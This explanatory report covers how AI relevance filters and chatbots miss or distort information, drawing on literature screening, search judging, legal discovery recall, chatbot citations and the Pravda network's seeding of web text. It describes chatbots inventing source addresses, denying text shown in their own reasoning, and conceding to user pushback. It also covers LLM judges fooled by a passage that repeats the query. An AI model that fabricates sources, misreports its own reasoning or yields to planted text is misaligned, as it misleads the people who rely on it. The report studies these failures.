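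The figures from Wang and colleagues are hard to interpret. People judged 53% of the 150 records relevant, but only 21% of all 1,888 records passed the screening. The 150 were supposed to be a random sample, and chance can't explain so large a difference. Either the people who labelled the sample used a looser standard than the screening did, or the screening discarded many relevant records. People did settle the cases in which the two models disagreed or either model's reported confidence was below 80%, so the review didn't depend on one model's decision.

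### Why the results vary so much

Adam and colleagues tested many prompts that no review team would use, so their average is a poor guide to what a careful team would get. Their results are more useful for showing what changes recall:

| | Recall | Irrelevant papers discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 80.5% | 46.3% |
| Abstracts | 86.6% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.5% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 36.4% |
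| Mistral Large | 83.4% | 48.4% |
| Prompt with no information about the review | 84.5% | 27.6% |
| Prompt with the review's selection criteria | 79.9% | 52.9% |

Giving the models the selection criteria made them stricter. They discarded almost twice as many irrelevant papers but also missed more relevant ones. The prompt with the best recall, 98.8%, consisted of the sentence "You are a world-class clinical researcher" and formatting instructions. It gave the models no reason to reject anything, and they discarded only 8.7% of the irrelevant papers. The researchers estimate that prompts like this one would save a review team just over a week of work. The prompts with the best balance of recall and precision would save more than eight weeks but miss over a quarter of the relevant papers.

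Detailed criteria don't have to lower recall if the prompt also explains how to handle unclear cases. Looareesuwan and colleagues gave their models detailed criteria, but told them to discard a study only if its abstract clearly contradicted a criterion. If information was missing, the models were to assume that the full article might supply it. The team used five example studies per review to adjust the prompt's wording, and aimed for 100% recall whatever the effect on workload. In contrast, Wang and colleagues told their models to keep a record only if it met all three criteria.

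*Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery* describes the same effect. The models applied the criteria more strictly than human reviewers, who tend to keep doubtful abstracts at this stage. Loosening the wording of the prompts raised recall to 98%. But the researchers wrote the new prompts after examining which studies the old ones had missed, so the improvement might be smaller in a new review.

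The choice of model matters even with identical prompts, as Qwen's 33 missed studies show. A newer model isn't necessarily better. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes a test by Behrouzian and colleagues on 1,000 abstracts from Cochrane reviews. Recall ranged from 32% to 72% for GPT-5.1 and from 18% to 92% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models did better when they had to decide immediately than when they could label a paper "unsure".

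AI filters miss more relevant studies on some topics than on others. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) used one model, gpt-oss-120b, to screen studies of seven diseases. Recall, the share of relevant studies the model kept, was 77% for Zika but 64% for Marburg virus. Adam and colleagues expect models to do worse in fields without standard terminology, because authors describe the same thing in different words.

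The studies also measure recall against different lists. Looareesuwan and colleagues counted only studies that the reviewers finally found eligible, while Wang and colleagues counted every record that looked relevant from its abstract. The second kind of list has a larger share of borderline records, so recall against it will usually be lower even if the filter is equally good.

People miss studies as well. Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 trial in which 280 participants screened 2,000 abstracts. One person found 86.6% of the relevant studies, and two people found 97.5%. Earlier work cited in *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* found that single screeners missed a median of 5% of relevant studies and 58% in the worst case. On the reviews where researchers have tested them, the best models are about as good as a pair of human reviewers.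 In Adam and colleagues' tests, the average run matched a single person's recall on abstracts but discarded only 31% of the irrelevant ones, while the person discarded 79%.

### What one missed trial can change

Many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials into one estimate. In a made-up case, four equally precise trials each find that a drug lowers a symptom score by 2 points, with a standard error of 2. The standard error of the combined estimate is 2 ÷ √4 = 1, and the 95% confidence interval is

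2 ± 1.96 × 1, or 0.04 to 3.96

Zero lies outside the interval, so the effect is statistically significant. If the filter misses one of the trials, the standard error becomes 2 ÷ √3 = 1.15, and the interval is

2 ± 1.96 × 1.15, or −0.26 to 4.26

The missed trial had the same result as the others, so the estimate is still 2 points, but the review would now report no significant effect.

*Decoding semi-automated title-abstract screening* reports a similar result for an older screening tool. The tool missed three studies that belonged in a review of antipsychotics. One, a 2002 trial, was part of eight meta-analyses comparing newer antipsychotics with a placebo for autism. Removing the trial changed whether one of the eight was statistically significant. The tool also missed one study in each of two other reviews with meta-analyses, but neither study was part of a meta-analysis.

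Evidence is mixed on whether missing studies change a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection* cites one earlier test in which relying on a single human screener substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases, and another in which it changed none. *The art and science of study identification* compares two reviews that reached different results and had each omitted some studies. Including the missing studies would probably have changed neither result. The results differed mainly because the reviews combined their studies differently.

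A filter does more damage if the studies it misses have something in common. Losing trials at random mostly makes the estimate less precise, as in the example above. But if the filter tends to miss trials from certain countries, and the drug works differently there, the estimate will be wrong. One study the older tool missed was written in Chinese with an English abstract, but a single case can't show whether the language was the reason.

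### Recall measured against an incomplete list

To calculate recall, researchers need to know every relevant document, but they usually know only those that somebody found. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* reports that the meta-analyses it examined had missed, on average, at least 10% of the studies they should have included. If a filter finds a study that the reviewers overlooked, a test against their list will count it as a false positive.

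*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares four ways of screening about 1,130 records. The researchers read the full article if any of the four kept the record, so they did not read the 209 articles that all four discarded. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of the 209. On a second look, 11 were clearly outside the review's scope, but the researchers could not rule out the other two without reading the full articles. The published recall figures leave out those two and any relevant articles among the remaining 196.

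Tests of search engines have the same gap on a larger scale. The Wikipedia collection that Saha and colleagues used has 2.7 million articles, but human judges read only those that at least one competing search system had returned. Researchers normally treat the rest as irrelevant. Lawyers can estimate what they missed by reading a sample of the discarded documents, but most search engine tests don't include that step.

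### Language models as judges of search results

Developers of search systems need ratings of how relevant their results are. Collecting these from people is slow and expensive, so many developers now use language models instead. Developers who tune a search engine to these ratings will pass the models' errors on to its users, although the models do not directly hide anything from the public.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models with human judges on passages from two years of TREC, a series of search tests. When the models had to choose between "relevant" and "not relevant", they rated 19% to 45% of the passages higher than the human judges had, and only 2% to 11% of them lower. With four grades, they rated 45% to 67% of the passages too high. Most of these errors were small, such as calling an unrelated passage slightly relevant.

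The models were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In the 2019 test, Qwen's average confidence was 97.7% when it correctly called a passage relevant and 97.6% when it wrongly called one relevant. A developer who sent only the low-confidence cases to a human would therefore catch few of the errors.

Length also affected the ratings. Shortening a passage usually lowered its rating, even though another model had confirmed that the meaning was the same. Lengthening a low-rated passage tended to raise its rating. Switching between active and passive sentences made almost no difference.

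Yu and colleagues then added one sentence to passages that were irrelevant to the query. For the query "do goldfish grow", they tried three kinds of sentence:

- an answer in other words, which said that "these orange cyprinids continue to increase in size"
- a sentence that contained the words "goldfish" and "grow" but said nothing about whether goldfish grow
- the query itself.

Adding a sentence that repeated the query greatly raised the grades some models gave a passage. Gemma gave most of these passages the highest grade, while Mistral and Qwen were much less affected. Passages with the real answer added usually got only one of the two middle grades. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise relevance without matching words, but a middle grade may be fair for a passage with one useful sentence. The high grades for passages with the repeated query are clearer errors,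 because the repetition added no information. All four models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may do better.

Saha and colleagues found that models can also be too strict. They tested three models on Wikipedia articles that human judges had already rated. For the 2009 queries, the share of correct ratings was:

| Model | Relevant articles | Irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked highly |
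|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 81% |

As a filter, Llama would let through most of the irrelevant articles in this group, and the two GPT models would discard about four in ten relevant ones. Llama's errors correlated only weakly (about 0.26) with how many of the query's words an article contained. This is compatible with the goldfish experiment, because repeating an entire query at the start of a passage is a much stronger cue than naturally occurring overlap.

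A model can also rate an article correctly because of the wrong passage. The human judges in this collection had highlighted the relevant text in each article, so Saha and colleagues asked the models to do the same. For the 2009 queries, the judges had also highlighted 58% to 62% of the text that GPT-4.1 mini highlighted, depending on the examples in the prompt. Llama often highlighted more than half of the article. Both models had more trouble when the relevant text was spread over several places, and Llama also struggled when that text was a small part of a long article.

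Saha and colleagues conclude that language models can save human judges a lot of work but cannot replace them. However, their experiment doesn't fully show why a model rated an article relevant. They asked for the rating and the highlighting in separate prompts, so the highlighted text may not be what led to the rating.

The best argument for these judges is that developers mostly use them to compare search systems, and individual errors matter less for that. If a judge rates every system's results a little too high, the order of the systems stays the same. Researchers measure how similar two rankings are with Kendall's tau:

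τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Saha and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' and people's rankings of search systems had a tau of 0.8 or higher. At 0.8, the two rankings put 90% of pairs in the same order. In another study they cite, tau fell to about 0.51 among the 20 best systems, which means the rankings would disagree on about 47 of the 190 pairs. A language model can therefore separate good search systems from bad ones, but it is much less reliable for choosing between the best ones, which is often what developers need to do.

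Mohtadi and Mackenzie cite work by Voorhees in which human judges often disagreed with one another, but the ranking of search systems stayed relatively stable whichever judges she used. In their own experiment, they told six models to judge from different points of view, such as that of a subject expert or of someone who checks evidence. The larger models ranked the systems in much the same order whichever point of view they took, but the smaller models' rankings were less stable.

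Errors don't cancel out if they favour one kind of system. Mohtadi and Mackenzie note that language models may give better ratings to search systems that also use language models. Even a search system with a good average score can discard the only study that answers a patient's question.

### Which claims and sources the public sees

Choosing which claims to check is also a form of relevance filtering, but there is no agreed list of claims worth checking, and newsrooms choose very differently. In Lim's comparison, fewer than one in four of the Washington Post's fact-checks covered statements that PolitiFact had also checked. A filter that had learned PolitiFact's preferences perfectly could therefore miss most of the claims the Post checked.

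Measuring recall for claims is laborious because it requires labelling every post in the test, as ClaimBuster's builders did with 1,000 tweets. Nobody can label every post on a social network, so the recall of a filter used on the whole network is unknown. A filter that looks for numbers and past-tense verbs, as ClaimBuster did, could also easily miss a claim such as "the minister is hiding the report".

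On X, several filters act one after another. Li and Bakker's program considered only posts that users had flagged and skipped about a third of them, and X's display rule then kept most of the program's notes from appearing. There are reasons for each filter, but a false post gets no visible correction from the program if any one of them excludes the post or its note. Grok checks the claims that users choose, so it never checks a false post that nobody doubts.

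AI search tools similarly choose sources for their readers, and their choices depend partly on the question. The models that DeVerna and colleagues tested cited almost only credible sources, but PolitiFact had already checked the claims used in the test, so good pages were easy to find. Forum AI asked about foreign policy and found that about a third of the answers cited state-controlled media.

Omitted sources are much harder to identify than cited ones. DeVerna and colleagues counted the citations and showed that they leaned left, but couldn't tell whether the tools had left out right-leaning sources of equal quality, because they didn't know which relevant pages existed for each claim. Usmanova and colleagues had a list of the relevant pages in their fixed collections. For claims from fact-checking websites, the best search method's first five results contained only 13% of the relevant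 pages. This may be partly because five results can't cover a claim with dozens of relevant pages, but an AI answer with five links has the same limit.

If large search tools share the weakness that Yu and colleagues found in small models, wording could also affect which sources people see. A page that repeats the user's question as its headline would have an advantage over an official report that answers it in technical language. The report may be the better source, but if the tool leaves it out, a reader who sees only the AI answer wouldn't know it exists.

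## How do the errors stay hidden?

To catch errors, people would have to read what a relevance filter discarded or check a chatbot's answer that already looks well supported. Lawyers have studied the problem closely because each side in a lawsuit has a strong reason to find out what the other side's filter missed.

### Nobody reads the discarded documents

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A large company may have to search millions of emails, so its lawyers use software that learns from their decisions about some documents to predict which others are relevant. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) says that much of the American civil justice system now depends on how accurate this software is.

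Suppose a company's filter keeps 50,000 of 1,000,000 documents, and 6,000 of the documents it keeps are relevant. Of the 950,000 it discards, 4,750 (0.5%) are also relevant.

| | Kept | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 6,000 | 4,750 | 10,750 |
| Irrelevant | 44,000 | 945,250 | 989,250 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

The company could truthfully say that 99.5% of the documents it discarded were irrelevant. Yet the filter found only 6,000 relevant documents and lost 4,750, so its recall is 6,000 ÷ 10,750, or about 56%. The elusion rate is only 0.5% because relevant documents are rare and the discard pile is very large. Only about 1.1% of the whole collection is relevant, so even if the filter discarded everything, 98.9% of the discards would be irrelevant. A random sample of 100 discarded documents would contain no relevant ones about 60% of the time.

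A larger sample helps, but it has limits too. Suppose the lawyers read 1,500 random discards and find nothing relevant. If a share p of the pile is relevant, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^1,500. At 95% confidence, the sample rules out every value of p for which that chance is below 5%. The largest value it can't rule out is therefore given by

(1 − p)^1,500 = 0.05, or p ≈ 0.2%

If up to 0.2% of the 950,000 discarded documents are relevant, the filter may have missed as many as 1,900. If it kept 6,000 relevant documents, its recall could be anywhere from about 76% to 100%. To be 95% confident that recall was at least 95%, the lawyers would have to read about 9,000 discards without finding a relevant one.

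### What a sound validation sample needs

A sample of the unread documents can't reveal mistakes that reviewers made on the documents they read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by an association of specialists in electronic discovery, explains why this matters in what is probably the most common kind of review. The software scores all the documents and sends the highest-scoring ones to human reviewers. It learns from their decisions, rescores the rest and sends more, until the reviewers are finding few relevant documents. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a relevant document, the other side never receives it, and the sample can't include it because it has already been read.

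ACEDS gives a made-up example with five million documents:

| | Reviewers accepted | Reviewers rejected | Nobody read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

If the lawyers sampled only the unread documents, they would assume that all 250,000 accepted documents were relevant and that none of the rejected ones were. They would estimate recall as 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, they would estimate it as 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

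The example is extreme, because 40% of the documents the reviewers rejected are relevant. If the figure were 5%, recall would be about 66%, still ten percentage points below the estimate from the unread documents alone.

Tests on real documents have found large gaps as well. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on 169,000 documents from a real review. ACEDS quotes five of their results:

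| Recall estimated from unread documents only | Recall estimated from all the groups |
|---|---|
| 94% | 65% |
| 91% | 55% |
| 89% | 69% |
| 67% | 42% |
| 40% | 24% |

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two recall estimates from a federal regulatory matter. The review software reported 100% recall because a sample of the documents it had discarded contained nothing relevant. An expert then read a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the review had classified each document, and estimated recall at 64%. Redgrave attributes the difference to the contract reviewers and the checks on their work, not to the software alone. Some of the difference may also come from disagreement about what was relevant, since the 64% measures the review against one expert's judgment.

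The people who make this argument have a stake in it. The ACEDS article is by Douglas Forrest, who advises plaintiffs and so usually works for the side that receives documents. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, who helped write the 2024 comparison, developed and trademarked their own review method, according to Guha and colleagues. These interests don't change the arithmetic, but it is less certain how often the gap is as wide as in these five results, because ACEDS may have picked the most striking ones.

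American courts have begun to require the fuller sample. In a 2018 case about chicken prices, Grossman, whom the court had appointed to help, wrote an order that called for a sample of 500 accepted documents, 500 rejected ones and 2,000 that nobody had read. A court later required samples of the same size in litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers. In April 2025 the judge in a case about insulin prices ordered a similar method after finding that the defendant's plan could produce "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". ACEDS reports all three orders, and Forrest has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in the Uber and insulin cases.

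Errors can stay hidden even when documents are drawn from every group, if the people who check them know which group each one came from. A checker who knows that the software or an earlier reviewer rejected every document in a batch will expect to find nothing relevant, and may miss relevant documents. The checkers should therefore get documents from all the groups mixed together, without their earlier labels.

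The sample also has to cover every step of the search. Companies often use search terms to narrow the collection before running the software on it. If the search terms find 50% of the relevant documents and the software finds 70% of those, the company has found 35% of all the relevant documents, but a sample taken after the first step would put recall at 70%. Because every sample leaves some uncertainty, the lawyers should report a range for recall as well as a single figure.

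### Links that don't support the answer

A chatbot's user sees the answer, but can still miss an error if the answer comes with convincing-looking sources. Most of the answers Grok gave on X in early 2026 named no source, so a careful reader could at least see that there was nothing to check. When an answer links to a page that doesn't exist, the reader has to click the link to find out.

Just Facts, an American research institute, tested this in 2026 with the paid versions of ChatGPT (5.5), Gemini (3.1 Pro), Grok (4.3) and Claude (Opus 4.7). It asked each of them 100 multiple-choice questions about American public policy and told them to list the web addresses of their sources. Its president, James Agresti, reports the results in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026). The chatbots answered 326 of the 400 questions correctly, or about 82%, but only 46% of their 419 sources were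 valid:

| What Just Facts found | Sources |
|---|---|
| A valid source | 192 |
| The page did not exist | 104 |
| The page did not answer the question | 77 |
| The page was about something else | 18 |
| The page contradicted the chatbot's answer | 15 |
| The page was itself false | 13 |

Of the 104 missing pages, 86 did not appear in Google or the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages. The chatbots probably made up most of these addresses. The other 18 may have been real pages that their owners moved or deleted.

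The quality of the sources said little about the accuracy of the answers. Just Facts published the share of correct answers separately for questions designed to draw out falsehoods from the left and from the right. These percentages fit a set of 67 questions of the left-wing kind and 33 of the right-wing kind, which gives the following totals:

| Chatbot | Correct answers | Valid sources |
|---|---|---|
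| Claude | 84% | 44% |
| ChatGPT | 81% | 57% |
| Gemini | 81% | 49% |
| Grok | 80% | 32% |

The four AI systems were almost equally accurate, but ChatGPT's sources were valid nearly twice as often as Grok's. Readers who don't open a bad link may therefore trust a wrong answer, while those who do may reject a correct one.

The 46% figure is a poor estimate of how often links fail in everyday use. Just Facts uploaded its questions in a spreadsheet, which is not how most people use a chatbot. Gemini couldn't read the file and at first answered questions that weren't in it. Chatbots answering a large batch of questions may also be more likely to write web addresses from memory instead of copying them from a search. The European Broadcasting Union's 2025 study, which asked ordinary news questions, found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers. That is still a lot, though it is a share of answers,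 not links.

Other features of the test probably made the answers look better than usual. Agresti points out that the questions were very precise and that many were already online in one of Just Facts' educational tools, where the chatbots could have found them. Multiple-choice questions are also easier than open ones. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on questions drawn from the same day's BBC reports. The best were over 90% accurate on multiple-choice questions, but their accuracy fell by 11% to 13% when they had to write the answers themselves.

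Just Facts also wrote the reference answers, some of which are disputable. Issues & Insights is an opinion site on the political right. Just Facts promotes its own research and teaches research skills, so it has an interest in showing that people need both. But it wrote down its methods before the test and published all the questions, answers and sources, so critics can check its judgments. The political results are weaker than the article's headline suggests. Three of the chatbots had a higher error rate on the left-wing questions and Grok had a higher rate on the right-wing questions, but only ChatGPT's difference was statistically significant. Neither Issues & Insights nor the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, which also covered the test, includes a reply from the AI companies.

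Asking a chatbot about its sources doesn't reliably reveal where an answer came from. While ChatGPT and Grok worked on the questions, the name "Just Facts" appeared in the temporary text that shows their reasoning. When Agresti asked about this, both denied it. Grok also denied ever citing the institute's website, although it had done so in one of its answers. Agresti calls some of this lying, but a model may have no access to text it displayed earlier.

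A chatbot's admission that it was wrong is weak evidence too. In a follow-up question about COVID-19 vaccine trials, Claude wrote that later evidence had "reversed" one of the findings. Just Facts objected, and Claude thanked it for the correction. Agresti treats this as confirming that Claude was wrong, but his article also cites research showing that chatbots tend to agree with their users, so Claude might have conceded even if it had been right.

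Invented sources can also get past professional readers. Agresti cites a 2026 study in The Lancet, a medical journal, which found 4,046 made-up references in 2,810 biomedical papers. All the papers had passed peer review, in which other scientists read a paper before publication. At the time of the study, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of them.

### Good sources and a wrong detail

Even when the links work and lead to respectable sites, the answer can be wrong. Forum AI's study of May 2026 is the best-known evidence for this. Across all the news questions that the start-up put to four chatbots, about 30% of the 12,542 answers contained at least one factual error, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. The rates were very uneven:

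| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% |
| Gemini | 25% |
| Claude | 41% |
| Grok | 43% |

Claude's sources had the best average quality score, yet about four in ten of its answers contained an error. Forum AI went further in a statement quoted by The Straits Times, saying that the most professional-looking answers were also "the most likely to contain buried factual errors". The comparison between the chatbots only partly supports this. Claude fits the description, but Grok had slightly more errors and weaker sources, with 74% of its answers citing a shop, consultancy or other commercial source. Four chatbots are too few to show a general link between polish and error, so it is safer to conclude only that good sources don't guarantee an accurate answer.

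Many of the errors are details readers would have no reason to question, such as a share price off by a few dollars or a market date off by a day. Claude attributed two quotations about the Democrats' use of social media to Raúl Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier, but the broadcaster NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. A reader who saw a familiar surname and a link to a respected broadcaster would probably not check further. Gemini said that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%.

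Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI judges, which it adjusted until they agreed with a group of experts 86% of the time. But a judge can have a fairly high agreement rate without catching any errors. If the experts found factual errors in 30% of the answers, a judge that passed every answer would agree with them 70% of the time.

The remaining 14% could bias the results in either direction, but it can't consist mainly of false alarms about facts. A judge that wrongly flagged 14% of accurate answers and missed 14% of flawed ones would report errors in at least 14% of any chatbot's answers, but ChatGPT's figure was only 9%. The judges may have disagreed with the experts more about political balance or the quality of sources, or they may have missed factual errors, in which case the true error rates would be higher than the published ones.

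Forum AI also has a business interest in the result. *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* presents AI judges trained by experts as the company's solution to the problem its study describes. The study's most widely quoted figure, that 90% of answers about elections were flawed, counts political lean and links to foreign state media as well as factual errors. Anthropic asked to see the data and said it trains Claude to be even-handed and to treat opposing views with equal depth. This reply addresses the charge of bias but not the finding about factual errors. The other three companies did not comment for the Bloomberg story that The Straits Times republished.

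Errors from paid chatbots have not always been easier to spot than errors from free ones. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*, a test from March 2025, found that the paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones. Those models are now old, but the finding shows that chatbots can start to sound more confident faster than they become more accurate.

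### A second model makes the same mistake

An obvious remedy is to have other models check the first one's work. Suppose that three checkers each get 5% of claims wrong, choosing between "true" and "false", and that their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Voting has cut the error rate to about a seventh of what it was. But if all three checkers get the same claims wrong, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, exactly as often as a single checker. Real models fall somewhere in between. In the next table, some of each checker's errors are common to all three, and the rest are independent:

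| Share of each checker's errors that all three make | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 5.0% |

When all the voters share 60% of the errors, the vote removes less than half of the total. The result also looks more trustworthy than it is, because the vote is unanimous on every shared error.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models on two large collections of test questions and a task that involved screening job applicants. In one of the collections, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more similar errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different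 companies, which suggests that better models may not be better at catching one another's mistakes.

The 60% can't be put directly into the table above because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. When the only choices are "true" and "false", two models that are wrong about a claim always give the same answer, so the relevant figure is how often both are wrong about the same claim.

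The 2026 tests include examples of this but don't fully measure it. When Forum AI asked for a comparison of childcare costs, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all exaggerated how unusual the United States is, through different errors such as overstating American costs or understating those abroad. A person who consulted all three would have found them in broad agreement.

Rzeczpospolita reports that all four chatbots in the Just Facts test said violent crime in the United States in 2023 was close to its lowest level in 50 years. Just Facts counted this as false. If the four had made errors independently, at their average rates for questions of the left-wing kind, the chance that all four would miss the same question would have been only about one in eight. But some questions are harder than others, which makes shared errors more likely even for models that have nothing else in common.

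The crime question also shows that agreement can be hard to interpret. Just Facts pointed to Justice Department figures in which violent crime rose by 37% from 2020 to 2023. But a rise over three years doesn't show that the level was high compared with the previous five decades. The US government measures violent crime in two ways, from police reports and from a survey of victims, and the two can move in different directions. The four chatbots may have agreed because they made the same mistake or because they relied on the other measure.

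Models can share errors because they learned from much of the same text, and models with web search can also find the same false page. This may be why Grok and Perplexity both confirmed the story about Chinese cargo planes flying military aid to Iran. Using models from different companies doesn't help much if they all rely on the same evidence.

Many research teams send a case to a person only when two models disagree. Wang and colleagues did this when screening medical studies, and also sent cases in which either model had low confidence. This method catches errors that only one model makes, but if both models confidently discard the same relevant study, nobody sees it. Rothermel and colleagues' collection of claims had a similar gap. They removed claims on which four models differed widely, but this check could not flag claims where all four misread a fact-checker's article in the same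 way.

People can find these errors by checking a random sample of the cases on which the models agree. As with discarded documents, 1,500 correct verdicts in a row would still be consistent with an error rate of about 0.2%. The checkers also need evidence that the models didn't have or didn't use. Full Fact's reporters, for example, could identify a fake council poster because they could ask the council.

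### The party that runs the filter chooses the figures

In a lawsuit, the company that has to hand over documents also runs the search for them, usually proposes how to measure the result, and may benefit if damaging documents stay hidden. Even if the recall it reports (the share of relevant documents the search found) is correct, the other side may still not learn what it most needs to know.

An average can hide errors even when no one is being dishonest. In a made-up case, a company holds 10,000 relevant documents about its prices and 500 about a safety complaint. Its filter finds 9,450 of the documents, so recall is 90%. But if 9,400 of these are about prices, the filter has found only 50 of the 500 about safety, or 10%. Guha and colleagues identify this as a weakness of the usual measures, which describe the whole collection and not the groups within it. The remedy is to sample each subject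 separately and report recall for each.

Legal scholars disagree about how serious the risk of deliberate abuse is. Lawyers withheld documents or overwhelmed opponents with irrelevant ones long before they used software, and some scholars fear that automation makes this harder to supervise. Guha and colleagues studied the potential abuses in detail and concluded that they are possible but that good review procedures can prevent them. They also argue that existing penalties limit the risk.

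People also disagree about how much the company should disclose. Some reformers want it to share the documents it used to train the software, while others want an independent party to test the results or the other side to run the search. Lawyers for defendants reply that such demands raise costs and force companies to reveal confidential information, and that plaintiffs use them as a weapon. Guha and colleagues favour better measurements and common tests over opening the whole process to the other side. A well-designed sample of the results can reveal missing documents even if nobody outside the company knows how the software works.

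Courts have tried to compromise. In a housing discrimination case against New York City, the plaintiffs complained that the city had trained its software badly. The judge disagreed, but examined the process privately and ordered the city to give more details about the training. In the insulin case, the judge was reluctant to impose the other side's measurements and accepted that a company is generally best placed to choose its own search method. But the company still had to show that its way of checking the results was reasonable, and it had not done so.

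The side that receives the documents can look for gaps without help from the company. It can check whether an employee's emails stop for several months, or whether a message mentions a report that is missing from the collection. It can also compare the documents with public records, such as a company's filings with financial regulators. ACEDS expects AI to make this work affordable for small teams of lawyers. A gap gives a judge a specific reason to order a further search, though it doesn't prove that anybody hid something.

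People who use a chatbot or a social network have no such procedure. They can't demand a sample of what the system left out, so they depend on what its owner publishes and on tests by outsiders. For example, Wack and Warren could count the confirming notes that ordinary users never see because X publishes the data and code of Community Notes.

Outside testers also make choices, such as which questions to ask and how to score the answers. Just Facts asked roughly twice as many questions aimed at left-wing falsehoods as at right-wing ones, so comparing the total errors on each side would be misleading. The percentages it published avoid this problem. Campbell Brown, Forum AI's chief executive, told Bloomberg in a story republished by The Straits Times that AI companies are "grading their own homework". Forum AI's grades depend on its own AI model, so outsiders need to be able to check those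 too. Repeated testing also helps. Full Fact, for example, put the same questions to chatbots before and after it published the answers.

None of these tests measures what a chatbot left out, because outsiders can't see the pages its search returned but it didn't use. To estimate an elusion rate for chatbots, as lawyers do for document searches, researchers would need the companies to keep those pages and let someone else sample them.

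## Who can influence an AI's verdicts?

A chatbot's verdict depends on the pages it finds, the text it learned from and the instructions it gets from the company that runs it. Anyone who publishes on the web can try to influence what it finds and learns. The company also controls its training, and governments can regulate the company.

### People who publish what the AI reads

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but hardly anyone reads them. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, therefore suspected that the network was aimed at AI systems, a tactic it named "LLM grooming".

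The best-known evidence that a propaganda network can influence chatbots' answers is NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It raised each claim in a neutral question, in a question that assumed the claim was true, and in a request meant to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in about a third of their answers, debunked it in 48% and did neither in 18%.

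Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, that chatbots cite such sites mostly because of "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. They put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern.

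| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 (tested in April) |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The studies found fairly similar rates of links to Pravda sites, but they differ much more on how often chatbots repeated false claims. The wording of the questions probably explains a lot of this difference. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that he did, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had. He had not, since Donald Trump's social network was never available in Ukraine. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution.

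A chatbot can accept the premise of a loaded question without having been exposed to any Pravda articles. The 33.6% figure therefore measures how often chatbots repeated claims that the network had spread, not how often they did so because of the network. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, which makes the audit hard to repeat.

Their own case for data voids rests on which questions produced the links:

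| Type of question | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims found only in pro-Kremlin sources | 160 | 20 |

Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites, and Grok gave the other six. Only four of these answers used the link to support a false claim. Gemini repeated false claims most often, in 14 of its 104 answers, but never linked to a Pravda site. Most of the false answers in this study therefore can't be traced to the Pravda network through their links.

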